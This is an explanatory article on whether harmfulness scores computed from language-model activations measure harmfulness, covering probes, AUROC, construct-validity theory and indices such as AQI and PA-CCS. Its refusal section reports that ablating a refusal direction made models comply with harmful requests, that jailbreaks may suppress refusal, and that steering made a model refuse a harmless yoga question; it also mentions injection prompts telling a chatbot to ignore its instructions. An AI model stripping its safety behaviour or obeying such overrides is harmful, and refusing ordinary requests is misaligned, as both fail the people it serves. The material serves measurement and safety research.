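# Validating Harmfulness Scores Computed from a Language Model's Activations and Weights

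## Internal harmfulness scores and what it means to validate them

A language model produces text through a long calculation, and researchers with access to the model can record the numbers used in that calculation. Some researchers combine these numbers into a harmfulness score, a single number meant to measure, for instance, how dangerous a user's request is or how strongly a model tends to give dangerous answers. Developers can use such a score to filter requests, monitor a model in service, or look for the parts of the model that produce bad behaviour. All of these uses assume that the score measures harmfulness, and validating the score means checking whether it does.

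In a common design, illustrated here with invented figures, a researcher collects 1,000 requests. Half are harmful, such as how to build a bomb, poison a relative or steal a password, and half are harmless, such as requests for bread recipes and holiday plans. The researcher runs every request through a model, records the model's internal state, and uses 800 of the requests to train a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts a label from that state. On the remaining 200 requests, the probe ranks nearly every harmful one above nearly every harmless one. The researcher concludes that the probe measures harmfulness.

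A simple classifier that counts how many words of a request appear on a short list (bomb, poison, steal, kill) does about as well as the probe on these 200 requests, without any access to the model. It works because the harmful requests contain such words and the recipes do not. The probe may rely on the same words, since a model's internal state contains a lot of information about the words it has just processed. We would expect a near-perfect ranking whether the probe measured harmfulness or detected trigger words. Testing which explanation is right requires harmless requests that contain trigger words and harmful requests that don't. For example, "How do I kill a frozen Python process?" is harmless but contains a trigger word, while "Which of my grandmother's pills could I swap without her noticing?" is harmful but contains none. The researcher's test set had no requests of either kind.

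### Weights, activations and directions

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from earlier tokens and adjusts the vectors. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every text. The activations are the intermediate results for one particular text, so they differ between texts, tokens and layers. A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers produces about 2.6 million activations for a 20-token request, counting one vector per token and layer.

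Researchers compute harmfulness scores from both activations and weights. An activation score describes one text as one model processes it. A parameter score covers a single weight, a group of weights or all of a model's weights, so it describes the model before it receives any text.

The simplest probe takes the activation *h* at one layer and one token, often the last token of the request, and computes

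*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *w* is a list of numbers as long as *h*, the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and *b* is a constant. The researcher fits *w* and *b* to labelled examples. Geometrically, each request is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions and *w* is a direction in that space. Projecting an activation onto the direction, which means measuring how far the point lies along it, gives a score. Training a probe is one way to find a direction, and there are others that need only averages.

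A probe with 4,096 parameters can fit almost any labelling of 800 examples exactly, even a random one. Researchers therefore test it on examples held out from training. This detects memorisation, but a probe that relies on trigger words can still score well, because those words are as common in the held-out requests as in the training ones.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes how probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations. They found many kinds of information there, but Barez and colleagues warn that what one may conclude from its presence still needs careful thought. If activations carry sentence length, grammar and topic, a probe trained to tell harmful from harmless requests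 can use any of these that correlates with the label.

### Reading an AUROC

Researchers usually report a probe's success as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If every harmful request is paired with every harmless one, the AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the harmful request scores higher, with ties counting as half. Suppose three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful requests at 0.9 and 0.7 each outscore all three harmless ones, and the one at 0.4 outscores two. The harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

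The AUROC uses only the order of the scores. Changing the 0.9 to 900 would leave it at 0.89, so a high AUROC does not mean that a request scoring 0.8 is twice as harmful as one scoring 0.4, or that a cut-off chosen on one dataset will work on another. The AUROC also depends heavily on the choice of harmless requests. If the harmless request at 0.1 were replaced with a question about the history of bomb disposal that scores 0.8, with the probe and the harmful requests unchanged, the harmful request would score higher in only six of the nine pairs and the AUROC would fall to 0.67.

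### Constructs and the relations expected of them

Psychologists faced the same problem earlier. They can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they have to infer these attributes from test scores. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the classic account of how to justify that inference, and called the inferred attribute a construct.

Cronbach and Meehl's worked example starts with a test X that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation is enough to show that X predicts sweating, but not that X measures proneness to anxiety. X might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat at that news too. The two interpretations imply different correlations with other measures. Cronbach and Meehl imagine further results in which X correlates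 .68 with an established anxiety scale and .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The negligible correlations matter as much as the high ones because they make ambition an unlikely explanation. Like the initial .50 correlation, the probe's near-perfect AUROC is a sound result that doesn't by itself establish what is being measured.

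The labels used to validate a probe are themselves measurements, so they don't settle what the probe measures. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates a patient as compulsively rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, and they doubt that such a rating deserves more trust than the test it is supposed to check. Annotators who label requests as harmful also work from imperfect signs. Cronbach and Meehl also consider too close a match with group labels suspicious, writing that an intelligence test item that correlated .95 with age among elementary school children "would surely be suspect". This warning applies only partly to probes. If a researcher compares flagrantly harmful requests with recipes, the data contain no borderline cases, and a good measure of harmfulness and a word list would separate the two groups equally well. A near-perfect AUROC on such data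 mostly reflects how easy the data are.

A score based on poor labels can still become more reliable than those labels. People first took thermometers seriously because the readings roughly matched what they felt by touch. Later, observers using thermometers agreed well with one another, measured melting points were nearly constant, and kinetic theory eventually explained why mercury expands with heat. By then touch had become a minor source of evidence about temperature. A researcher would need a comparable series of results to trust a probe over its own training labels.

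The whole set of expected relations around a construct is what Cronbach and Meehl call its nomological network, a web of laws, which may be merely statistical. The laws connect observable quantities with one another, constructs with observables, and constructs with other constructs. Some of them have to involve observables, or no result could ever count against the theory. For harmfulness, a first sketch might include these expectations:

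- Rewording a dangerous request politely leaves its score high.
- A safety question that mentions explosives scores low.
- Requests that experts judge more dangerous score higher.
- In a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, high scores go with refusals. If someone removes the refusal training, the scores stay high while the refusals stop.

The last expectation separates harmfulness from refusal, a different construct that a careless dataset can easily mix up with it. That expectation also depends on how harmfulness is defined. Cronbach and Meehl insist that people must share roughly the same network before they can validate anything publicly. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Two researchers will disagree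 in the same way if one uses "harmful" to describe the request and the other uses it to describe the model's answer. *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2022) separates validity from construct legitimacy, which is whether the construct itself is sound. A model may represent fraud, self-harm and bomb-making too differently for any single score to cover them.

Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists quantify validity with a nomological network, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

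### Kinds of evidence

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this programme into a procedure. They argue that every test combines a trait with a method, and that the method itself affects the scores. In one dataset on schoolchildren that they reprint, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with classmates' ratings of honesty, but only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The courtesy ratings reflected the rating method much more than they reflected courtesy. For a probe, the method includes the dataset, the layer, the token position and the wrapper, meaning any framing text the researcher puts around each request.

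Reliability is the extent to which a score stays the same when incidental choices in the measurement change. Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity at opposite ends of a scale, where reliability is agreement between very similar methods and validity is agreement between very different ones. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, distinguishes several forms of reliability. Activation scores have test–retest reliability, or stability on repeated measurement, almost automatically, because the same weights and the same text give the same activations apart from rounding. Parallel-forms reliability is harder to achieve because it requires stability across prompts that differ in wording but agree in meaning. Lin cites a case in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's apparent moral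 preferences. That result concerns outputs, and it doesn't show whether activation scores are as fragile. Even high reliability would not make the probe's score valid, since a word count also gives the same answer every time but does not measure harmfulness.

Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods meant to measure the same construct. The methods have to differ enough that they are unlikely to make the same errors. Two probes trained on the same 800 requests will give similar scores whether they both detect harm or both detect trigger words. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), which concerns tests of AI agents, makes the general point that when methods agree on a distorted signal, they agree only on the distortion.

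Discriminant evidence shows that a score is independent of things it is not meant to measure, such as a request's length or vocabulary. Cronbach and Meehl show how to use a correlation with one of these things to estimate the least amount of a test's variance that is irrelevant. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with an arithmetic test, then at least .40², or 16 per cent, of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. In ordinary text, harmful requests contain more violent words than harmless ones, so even an ideal harmfulness score would correlate with vocabulary. To apply the bound to such a score, a researcher has to assemble requests in which these words are equally common among the harmful and the harmless.

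A score has predictive evidence when it forecasts an outcome that was not used to compute it, such as whether the model goes on to give dangerous instructions. Sometimes that is all a user needs. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, only whether the block test predicts something that matters on the job. Causal evidence comes from intervening on the model or its input and observing what changes. How much weight causal evidence should carry depends on what validity is, and theorists disagree about that.

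### Messick against Borsboom

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) defines validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores and the actions people take on them, rather than as a property of the test itself. Validity faces two main threats. A test may cover too little of the construct it is meant to measure, as a harmfulness score would if its training data contained violence but no fraud. Or its scores may vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. For example, extraneous clues in a test item may let people answer correctly without the ability being tested, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant easiness. Trigger words are such clues for a harmfulness score. Messick also counts the social consequences of using a test as part of its validity, but a bad consequence counts against the test only when it stems from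 one of these faults in the measurement.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject this broad view of validity. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Their definition does not include correlations with other measures. They argue that validity research should instead examine how the attribute affects the scores.

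Suppose a company uses the trigger-word probe as a filter, and its users phrase their dangerous requests so bluntly that the filter catches almost all of them. Under Messick's view, the company can defend the narrow claim that the filter works on this service, even if it rejects the claim that the filter measures harmfulness. It would also have to examine the filter's mistakes. If the filter blocks a nurse who asks about lethal doses because her question contains a trigger word, the harm comes from something irrelevant to the construct and counts against using the score. For Borsboom and colleagues, the filter's record doesn't determine whether the score is valid. On their account, the score measures vocabulary because differences in vocabulary cause it to vary.

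To apply the causal definition to a harmfulness score, a researcher must first decide which attribute the score is meant to measure. If it is the harmfulness of the request, the researcher should change what the request would bring about, keep the wording as constant as possible, and check that the score changes accordingly. If it is an internal state of the model that registers harm, the researcher has to show that the state exists and that the score depends on it.

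Researchers can alter a language model's activations directly, which they cannot do with a student's anxiety, but this is less of an advantage than it may seem. Adding a direction to an activation always raises the activation's projection onto that direction, whatever the direction represents, so a higher score after such a change is not evidence that the direction represents harmfulness. If the model's behaviour also changes, this shows that the direction influences behaviour, but the definition of Borsboom and colleagues concerns the link from the attribute to the score.

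### From psychological tests to AI evaluation

These ideas entered AI research through the study of outputs. Caban credits Jacobs and Wallach (2021) with showing that measures of algorithmic fairness routinely capture something other than what their users claim. Bean and colleagues (2025) applied construct validity to language model benchmarks in *Measuring what matters*. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) cites their work as evidence that many benchmarks also measure abilities unrelated to the one they are supposed to test.

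Freiesleben favors the nomological network, which defines a capability by its relations to tasks and to other capabilities. Freiesleben argues that the causal account is too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute beyond behaving in certain ways. Interpretability research might one day identify such an attribute, but so far it has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. Messick's approach, Freiesleben argues, gives little help in saying what the construct is. Borsboom and colleagues had objected to nomological networks on the grounds that hardly any psychological term can be defined by its relations alone. Freiesleben answers that psychologists' networks are sparse because psychologists cannot test the same people on everything, whereas it is easy to give the same language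 model another test.

That practical advantage holds for harmfulness scores too, since a researcher can run thousands of contrasting requests through one model. The case against the causal account applies less well to them. A benchmark records what a model does, so researchers can report a benchmark score without claiming anything about the model's internals. But if they say that a model represents harmfulness and that a probe detects the representation, they are claiming that an internal attribute exists and affects the probe's score. Lin applies the same test to questionnaires given to language models and argues that favourable statistics don't establish what, if anything, a score refers to in the model.

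The evidence a researcher needs therefore depends on the claim. For psychological studies, Lin's *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2026) requires a record of accuracy for a model that merely sorts texts, and of reliability if the model will be used repeatedly. It requires interventions on the model's internals only when the researcher claims that the model works in a way analogous to a human mind. By analogy, a company that claims only that its score ranks its own users' requests correctly can support that claim with evidence of accuracy and reliability, but a claim about what the model represents also requires interventions. Correlations are still useful for testing such a claim. Freiesleben points out that a real causal structure would produce systematic correlations, so a harmfulness score that lacks the expected ones is also doubtful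 on the causal account, unless the expectations were wrong.

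## How a harmfulness score is computed from activations

Most activation scores are computed using the same steps as the probe in the previous section, often followed by a cut-off above which a text counts as harmful. Each step involves choices that don't show in the final number, and published descriptions often omit some of them.

### From texts to activations

The pipeline in *Skin-Deep* (2026), a study of how fragile models' safety training is, starts with 500 harmful requests and 500 ordinary, harmless instructions. The harmful requests come from three public collections (AdvBench, HarmBench and BeaverTails), and the harmless instructions come from two others (Alpaca and OASST). The researchers matched the two groups by token count, so length can't easily separate them, but differences in style still might, because no collection contributed to both groups.

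Naming the prompt collections also doesn't define "harmful", because collections can label different things. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) takes malicious prompts from three collections. The label marks harmful instructions in AdvBench, but in the other two it marks prompt injections, which are attempts to override the instructions a system has already received. A prompt that tells a chatbot to ignore its instructions and write a poem is malicious in that second sense, even though the poem wouldn't harm anyone.

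The next step is to run the model on the request. A chat model normally receives a request inside a template, whose markers show where the user's turn begins and ends. Researchers can keep the template or leave it out, and *Skin-Deep* does each for a different analysis. With the template, the last token is usually a marker rather than the last word of the request.

Papers often omit smaller details of how they compute a score. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, reconstructed published probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The published descriptions omitted whether the researchers had cut off long prompts, which characters marked line breaks, whether blank tokens and the start-of-text token were dropped before averaging, and which layers were compared. In Noël's tests, these choices changed the score by more than the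 effects the studies had reported. A harmfulness probe requires the same choices, though their effect may be larger or smaller.

Then the researcher picks a layer and a token position. *COSMIC* (2025), which looks for a refusal direction, computes a candidate direction at every layer for each of the last five tokens after the instruction, then selects one. A model with 32 layers therefore has 160 candidates. If a researcher picks the candidate that best separates a set of texts and reports its AUROC on the same texts, the figure will be too high, because some candidates separate those texts well by chance. A description should state how many candidates there were and which data were used to choose between them.

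The token position can also change what a score measures. According to the summary in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal at later tokens. The same calculation on the same texts could then give a harmfulness direction at one token and a refusal direction a few tokens later.

No single token position works for every model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a last-token probe worked in the middle-to-late layers of five models, but in a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, it stayed near chance in all but the first few layers. For that model, the researchers also averaged the score over all the prompt's tokens. Averaging can hide a short dangerous passage in a long text. Suppose a document has 1,000 tokens, and 20 consecutive tokens form a dangerous passage. If those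 tokens each score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.88, so the document looks harmless. If the researcher instead averages within a sliding window of 20 tokens and keeps the highest result, the document scores 5. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) compares several such rules, including some with learned token weights.

### Fitting the score

The simplest way to fit a direction is to subtract averages. Let *μ*₊ be the mean activation of the harmful texts and *μ*₋ the mean activation of the harmless ones. The difference-of-means direction, as *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) gives it, is

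*r* = (*μ*₊ − *μ*₋) / ‖*μ*₊ − *μ*₋‖

where the double bars stand for length, so that *r* has length 1. The score of a new activation *h* is its projection *r* · *h*.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with a harmful mean of (3, 1) and a harmless mean of (1, 0). The difference between the means is (2, 1), and dividing it by its length, √5, gives *r*, which is about (0.89, 0.45). A new activation at (2, 2) gets a score of (2 × 2 + 1 × 2)/√5 = 6/√5, or about 2.68. The midpoint between the two means, (2, 0.5), gets a score of 4.5/√5, or about 2.01. A cut-off at the midpoint's score therefore classifies the new activation as harmful.

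The verdict depends entirely on the second coordinate, because the new activation lies exactly halfway between the means in the first. Its second coordinate is 2, which is higher than the average of either group. If that coordinate measured how violent the vocabulary is, the text would count as harmful because of its words. According to *One Token Can Be Enough*, the difference of means approximately isolates the intended property when everything else in the activations has a similar average in both groups. Any other property whose average differs between the groups becomes part of the direction.

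A logistic probe uses the same data differently. It turns the linear score from the previous section into a probability,

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

and the researcher adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the average of

−(*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*))

where *y* is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. This loss is large when the probe gives a confident wrong answer. The difference of means ignores how widely the activations scatter around each mean, whereas logistic regression takes the scatter into account and gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot within each group.

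In the two-dimensional example, suppose both groups follow normal distributions with a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second, with no correlation between them. Given enough texts, half of them harmful, logistic regression gives *w* = (2, 0.25) and *b* = −4.125. It still classifies (2, 2) as harmful, but only with a probability of 0.59. The two methods classify an activation at (1.5, 2) differently. Its projection onto *r* is 5/√5, above the midpoint's 4.5/√5, so the difference of means classifies it as harmful, but the logistic probe gives it only a 0.35 probability of being harmful.

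When a probe has enough weights to fit its training texts exactly, many different directions fit them, and the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, and the strength of the penalty helps determine which direction they get. A description that mentions only "logistic regression" omits the penalty and its strength.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) uses two scores to show why held-out labels can't reveal that a direction also responds to something other than harmfulness. Let *T* be 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one, and let *N* be 1 if the text has some other feature, such as violent vocabulary, and 0 if not. The first score is *T*, and the second is *T* + *αN*, where *α* is between 0 and 1. If *α* is 0.5, the second score is 0 or 0.5 for harmless texts and 1 or 1.5 for harmful ones. Both scores rank every harmful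 text above every harmless one, so both have an AUROC of 1, but adding a violent word to a harmless text raises only the second score.

### Setting a threshold

A cut-off at the midpoint suits data in which half the texts are harmful, but such data is rare in practice. Suppose a filter catches 90 per cent of harmful texts and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones. If half of all texts are harmful, nine in ten of the texts it flags are harmful, but that share falls to about a quarter if only 3.7 per cent of all texts are harmful.

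Mishra and colleagues found roughly this rate in the 41,944 prompt–response pairs they collected, of which 3.66 per cent contained a harmful response. Their classifiers read text, but the same procedure can be used for scores computed from activations. They chose the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms on a validation set, then kept it fixed for the test set. Readers of such a study need to know which data were used to choose the threshold and what share of those data was harmful, because the same threshold can produce many more false alarms on data with a different share.

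### Grading a whole model with the Alignment Quality Index

Some researchers grade whole models as well as texts. They measure how far apart a model's activations for safe and unsafe texts lie, and treat a wide gap as a sign that the model is well aligned, meaning that it follows human values and safety rules. N-GLARE and the Latent Vulnerability Score also grade models. Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025) proposed the Alignment Quality Index (AQI) in *Beyond Refusals* because they consider measures of a model's outputs too easy to fool.

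The texts come from LITMUS, a dataset of 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe one-line prompts. Borah and colleagues took the safe prompts from a benchmark of exam questions and the unsafe ones from collections of harmful requests and hate speech. For example, "What's the official language of Suriname?" is a safe prompt and "How can I launder money without detection?" is an unsafe one.

For each text, the method combines the activations of all layers into a weighted average,

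*h̃* = Σ *α*ₗ *h*ₗ

where *h*ₗ is the activation at layer *l* and the weights *α*ₗ are non-negative and add up to 1. Borah and colleagues choose the weights that push safe and unsafe texts apart. Part of the separation that the index then measures is therefore a result of this tuning, and a fair test would need texts that played no part in it.

Two indices from the statistics of clustering measure the separation. With *n* texts in two groups, let *W* be the sum of the squared distances between each text and the mean of its own group, and let *D* be the distance between the two means. The Xie–Beni index is

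XBI = *W* / (*n* *D*²)

and is low when the groups are compact and far apart. The Calinski–Harabasz index is

CHI = (*B* / *W*) × (*n* − 2)

where *B* adds up the squared distances from each group's mean to the overall mean, counted once for every text in the group. It is high when the groups are compact and far apart. The AQI combines them as

AQI = *λ* / XBI + (1 − *λ*) × CHI

with *λ* set to 0.5 by default. Borah and colleagues argue that the indices complement each other, because XBI captures local compactness and CHI global separation.

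For two groups of equal size, however, they contain the same information. Each group's mean then lies *D*/2 from the overall mean, so *B* = *nD*²/4. Since *W* = XBI × *nD*², it follows that CHI = (*n* − 2)/(4 XBI). Substituting this into the formula with *λ* = 0.5 gives

AQI = (*n* + 2) / (8 XBI)

so the index also grows with the number of texts. In the two-dimensional example, the squared distance between the means is 5 and the average squared distance within a group is 1 + 4 = 5, which makes XBI equal to 1. The AQI is then 12.75 with 100 texts and 125.25 with 1,000, although the activations are distributed in the same way.

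The paper's AQI values are normalised to lie between 0 and 1, and its appendices contain other versions of the formula. One multiplies powers of the two indices instead of adding the indices. Another replaces XBI with a quantity based on the closest pair of safe and unsafe texts, which rises with separation, whereas XBI falls. Borah and colleagues report an XBI of 0.097 and a CHI of 18.2 for batches of 128 texts. For a balanced batch, the formulas above would imply a CHI of about 325, so at least one of these figures must come from a different version, and reproducing an AQI requires knowing which version was used.

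To support the index, Borah and colleagues compare it with two measures in which a language model grades the answers. Three variants of Llama-2-Chat 7B, each with different training, had AQIs of 0.85, 0.78 and 0.65, and one of the graders gave them 0.82, 0.75 and 0.60. This is convergent evidence, though from only three models. They also tested the first variant on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and its AQI was 0.40 instead of 0.85. Only the prompts had changed, so neither number can serve as a grade for the model unless one also specifies the prompts.

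Borah and colleagues also present cases in which the AQI and the graders disagree. After further training on ordinary conversations, a model's AQI fell from 0.85 to 0.68, while the graders' score for its answers barely changed (0.83 to 0.82). They interpret the drop as an early warning. But the comparison includes no later stage at which the answers got worse, so the drop might equally be a harmless change in how the model represents these texts.

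In another test, Borah and colleagues varied the randomness with which the model chose its words. The grades fell from 0.82 to 0.42, while the AQI stayed between 0.81 and 0.84. Activation scores are almost automatically stable in this way, so the result is little evidence of what the index measures. Rewording the prompts lowered the AQI by 6 per cent in the largest model tested and by 45 per cent in the smallest, even though the abstract describes the index as prompt-invariant. They attribute this drop to weaker safety representations in small models. They also acknowledge that differences in vocabulary or topic can produce spurious clusters, and exam questions differ from hate speech in both.

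### Polarity-aware contrast-consistent search

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) uses more closely matched texts, pairing each harmful statement with a safe one on the same subject. Some pairs differ only by the word "not", while others are worded differently, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields".

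Their method builds on contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find out what a model treats as true without using labels. The researcher appends "Yes" to one copy of a statement and "No" to another, and trains a probe that gives each copy a score between 0 and 1. Writing *p*(+) for the score with "Yes" and *p*(−) for the score with "No", the loss for one statement is

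(*p*(+) − (1 − *p*(−)))² + min(*p*(+), *p*(−))²

The first term pushes the two scores to add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term pushes one of the scores towards 0.

The polarity-aware version (PA-CCS) applies this to both members of a pair, which gives four scores: *p*(S+) and *p*(S−) for the safe statement, and *p*(H+) and *p*(H−) for the harmful one. A consistent model that agrees with the safe statement should reject the harmful one, so *p*(S+) should be close to *p*(H−), and *p*(S−) close to *p*(H+). Polar-Consistency (PC) measures the departure from this pattern:

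PC = ½ ((*p*(S+) − *p*(H−))² + (*p*(S−) − *p*(H+))²) × sign(*p*(S+) − *p*(H+)) × sign(*p*(H−) − *p*(S−))

The signs make PC negative if the probe favours the safe statement with one suffix and the harmful statement with the other. The Contradiction Index (CI) is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

CI = *p*(S+) × *p*(H+) + *p*(S−) × *p*(H−)

Sadiekh and colleagues illustrate the two measures with simulated scores:

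| Simulated case | *p*(S+) | *p*(S−) | *p*(H+) | *p*(H−) | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Prefers the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |

PC and CI measure consistency. Exchanging the safe and harmful statements in their formulas leaves both unchanged, so a model that consistently prefers harmful statements gets almost the same values as one that consistently prefers safe ones.

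Sadiekh and colleagues therefore also report how accurately the scores separate safe from harmful statements. But the CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". If each statement's two scores sum to 1, replacing every *p* with 1 − *p* doesn't change the loss. Researchers therefore need information from outside the training procedure to tell whether a model favours the safe or the harmful side.

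Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the probe reached an accuracy of 0.75 or more in 28 per cent of layers, compared with 1.6 per cent in smaller models. Models with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had higher accuracy and lower PC and CI than models without it. They conclude that this training improves internal alignment.

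The main control replaces "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Among the larger models, this changed PC by 0.274 and CI by 0.322 on average, while the difference between pairs built with "not" and the dataset that also included reworded pairs was only 0.030 for PC and 0.073 for CI. Detecting "not" would not be enough to separate the statements, since it appears in 52.8 per cent of the harmful ones and 47.5 per cent of the safe ones. The control is reasonable evidence that the scores depend on how "not" changes the meaning of a sentence. It is weaker evidence that they measure harmfulness, because a probe that tracked truth or social acceptability would respond to "not" in the same way.

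### Whether separation implies safety

Both approaches treat an orderly internal distinction between safe and harmful texts as a good sign, but a model can distinguish harmful requests sharply and still comply with them. As noted earlier, a good measure of how harmful requests are should still work after refusal training is removed, so we can't use it to tell whether the model still refuses them.

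*HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge in certain layers, most strongly in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The paper hypothesises that some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, work by suppressing the refusal direction whether or not the harm signal is present. If so, a model could answer a harmful request even when its activations contain the harm signal.

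Mishra and colleagues' data show that a grade based on requests alone would miss large differences in how often models respond harmfully. They gave the same 6,000 prompts to seven models and used a language model to judge the responses, after checking its judgements against those of two people. The share of harmful responses ranged from 1.5 per cent for Qwen 2.5 14B to 6.2 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18. Mishra and colleagues did not record activations, but suppose that a probe in each model had perfectly separated the malicious prompts from the benign ones. All seven probes would have had an AUROC of 1, although one model gave harmful responses about four times as often as another.

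## Telling harmful requests, refusals and unsafe answers apart

Much of the work on harmfulness scores grew out of research on refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a difference-of-means direction at every layer for each token the chat template adds after the instruction. They then chose the direction that best controlled refusal on another 32 instructions of each kind while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

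They then intervened on the models in two ways. Ablation removes the direction from an activation *x*:

*x*′ = *x* − (*r* · *x*) *r*

where *r* has length 1. If *r* is (0.6, 0.8) and *x* is (2, 1), the projection is 2, so *x*′ is (0.8, −0.6), and its projection onto *r* is 0. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token, and the models then answered harmful requests that they had refused before. Building the same change permanently into the weights of Qwen 7B raised the share of 159 harmful requests it complied with from 7.0 to 79.2 per cent. The other intervention adds the direction at one layer, and it made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

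The yoga reply has two possible explanations. The direction may trigger a refusal, which the model then justifies with a plausible reason. Or it may make the model treat yoga as harmful and therefore refuse. The data used to find the direction can't distinguish between these explanations, because the models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions and hardly any of the harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues reasonably called it a refusal direction, since they selected it for its effect on refusals. But other researchers have often assumed that it also represents harmfulness, and have used it to predict whether a request is harmful.

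The effect on refusal has also been found in newer models. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that adding a model-specific direction raised the refusal rate by 4 to 39 percentage points in eight models, while random directions of the same size changed it by at most 2 points. There is less support for the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 types of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, although steering with any of them had similar effects.

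### Three properties and four combinations

A score that someone calls "harmfulness" may track any of three properties:

- The request is harmful, meaning that carrying it out would help to cause harm.
- The model is about to refuse.
- The answer will be unsafe, meaning that the text the model produces will itself be dangerous.

Safety datasets sometimes label all three. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, describes one test set with separate labels for the harmfulness of the prompt, the harmfulness of the response and refusal. Crossing the first two properties gives four combinations, and these largely determine the third:

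| Request | Model's response | Harmful request? | Refusal? | Unsafe answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harmful | Complies | Yes | No | Usually |
| Harmless | Refuses | No | Yes | No |
| Harmless | Complies | No | No | Rarely |

Safety training aims to make models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so in most examples in ordinary probe training data, the request is either harmful and refused or harmless and answered. Suppose a dataset has 500 harmful requests, of which the model refuses 490, and 500 harmless ones, of which it refuses 10. A score that detects refusal perfectly and nothing else would have an AUROC of 0.98 for detecting harmful requests. If the model instead refused half of each group, the same score would have an AUROC of 0.5.

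To separate these properties, a researcher has to hold one of them fixed while varying another. Refused harmful and refused harmless requests differ in harmfulness but not refusal, while refused and answered harmless requests differ only in refusal. Comparing refused and answered harmful requests doesn't isolate refusal, because the answers also change from safe to unsafe. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that directions computed from successful and failed attacks had little similarity to harmfulness directions and varied more between models. Such directions could reflect refusal, the danger of the coming answer, or both.

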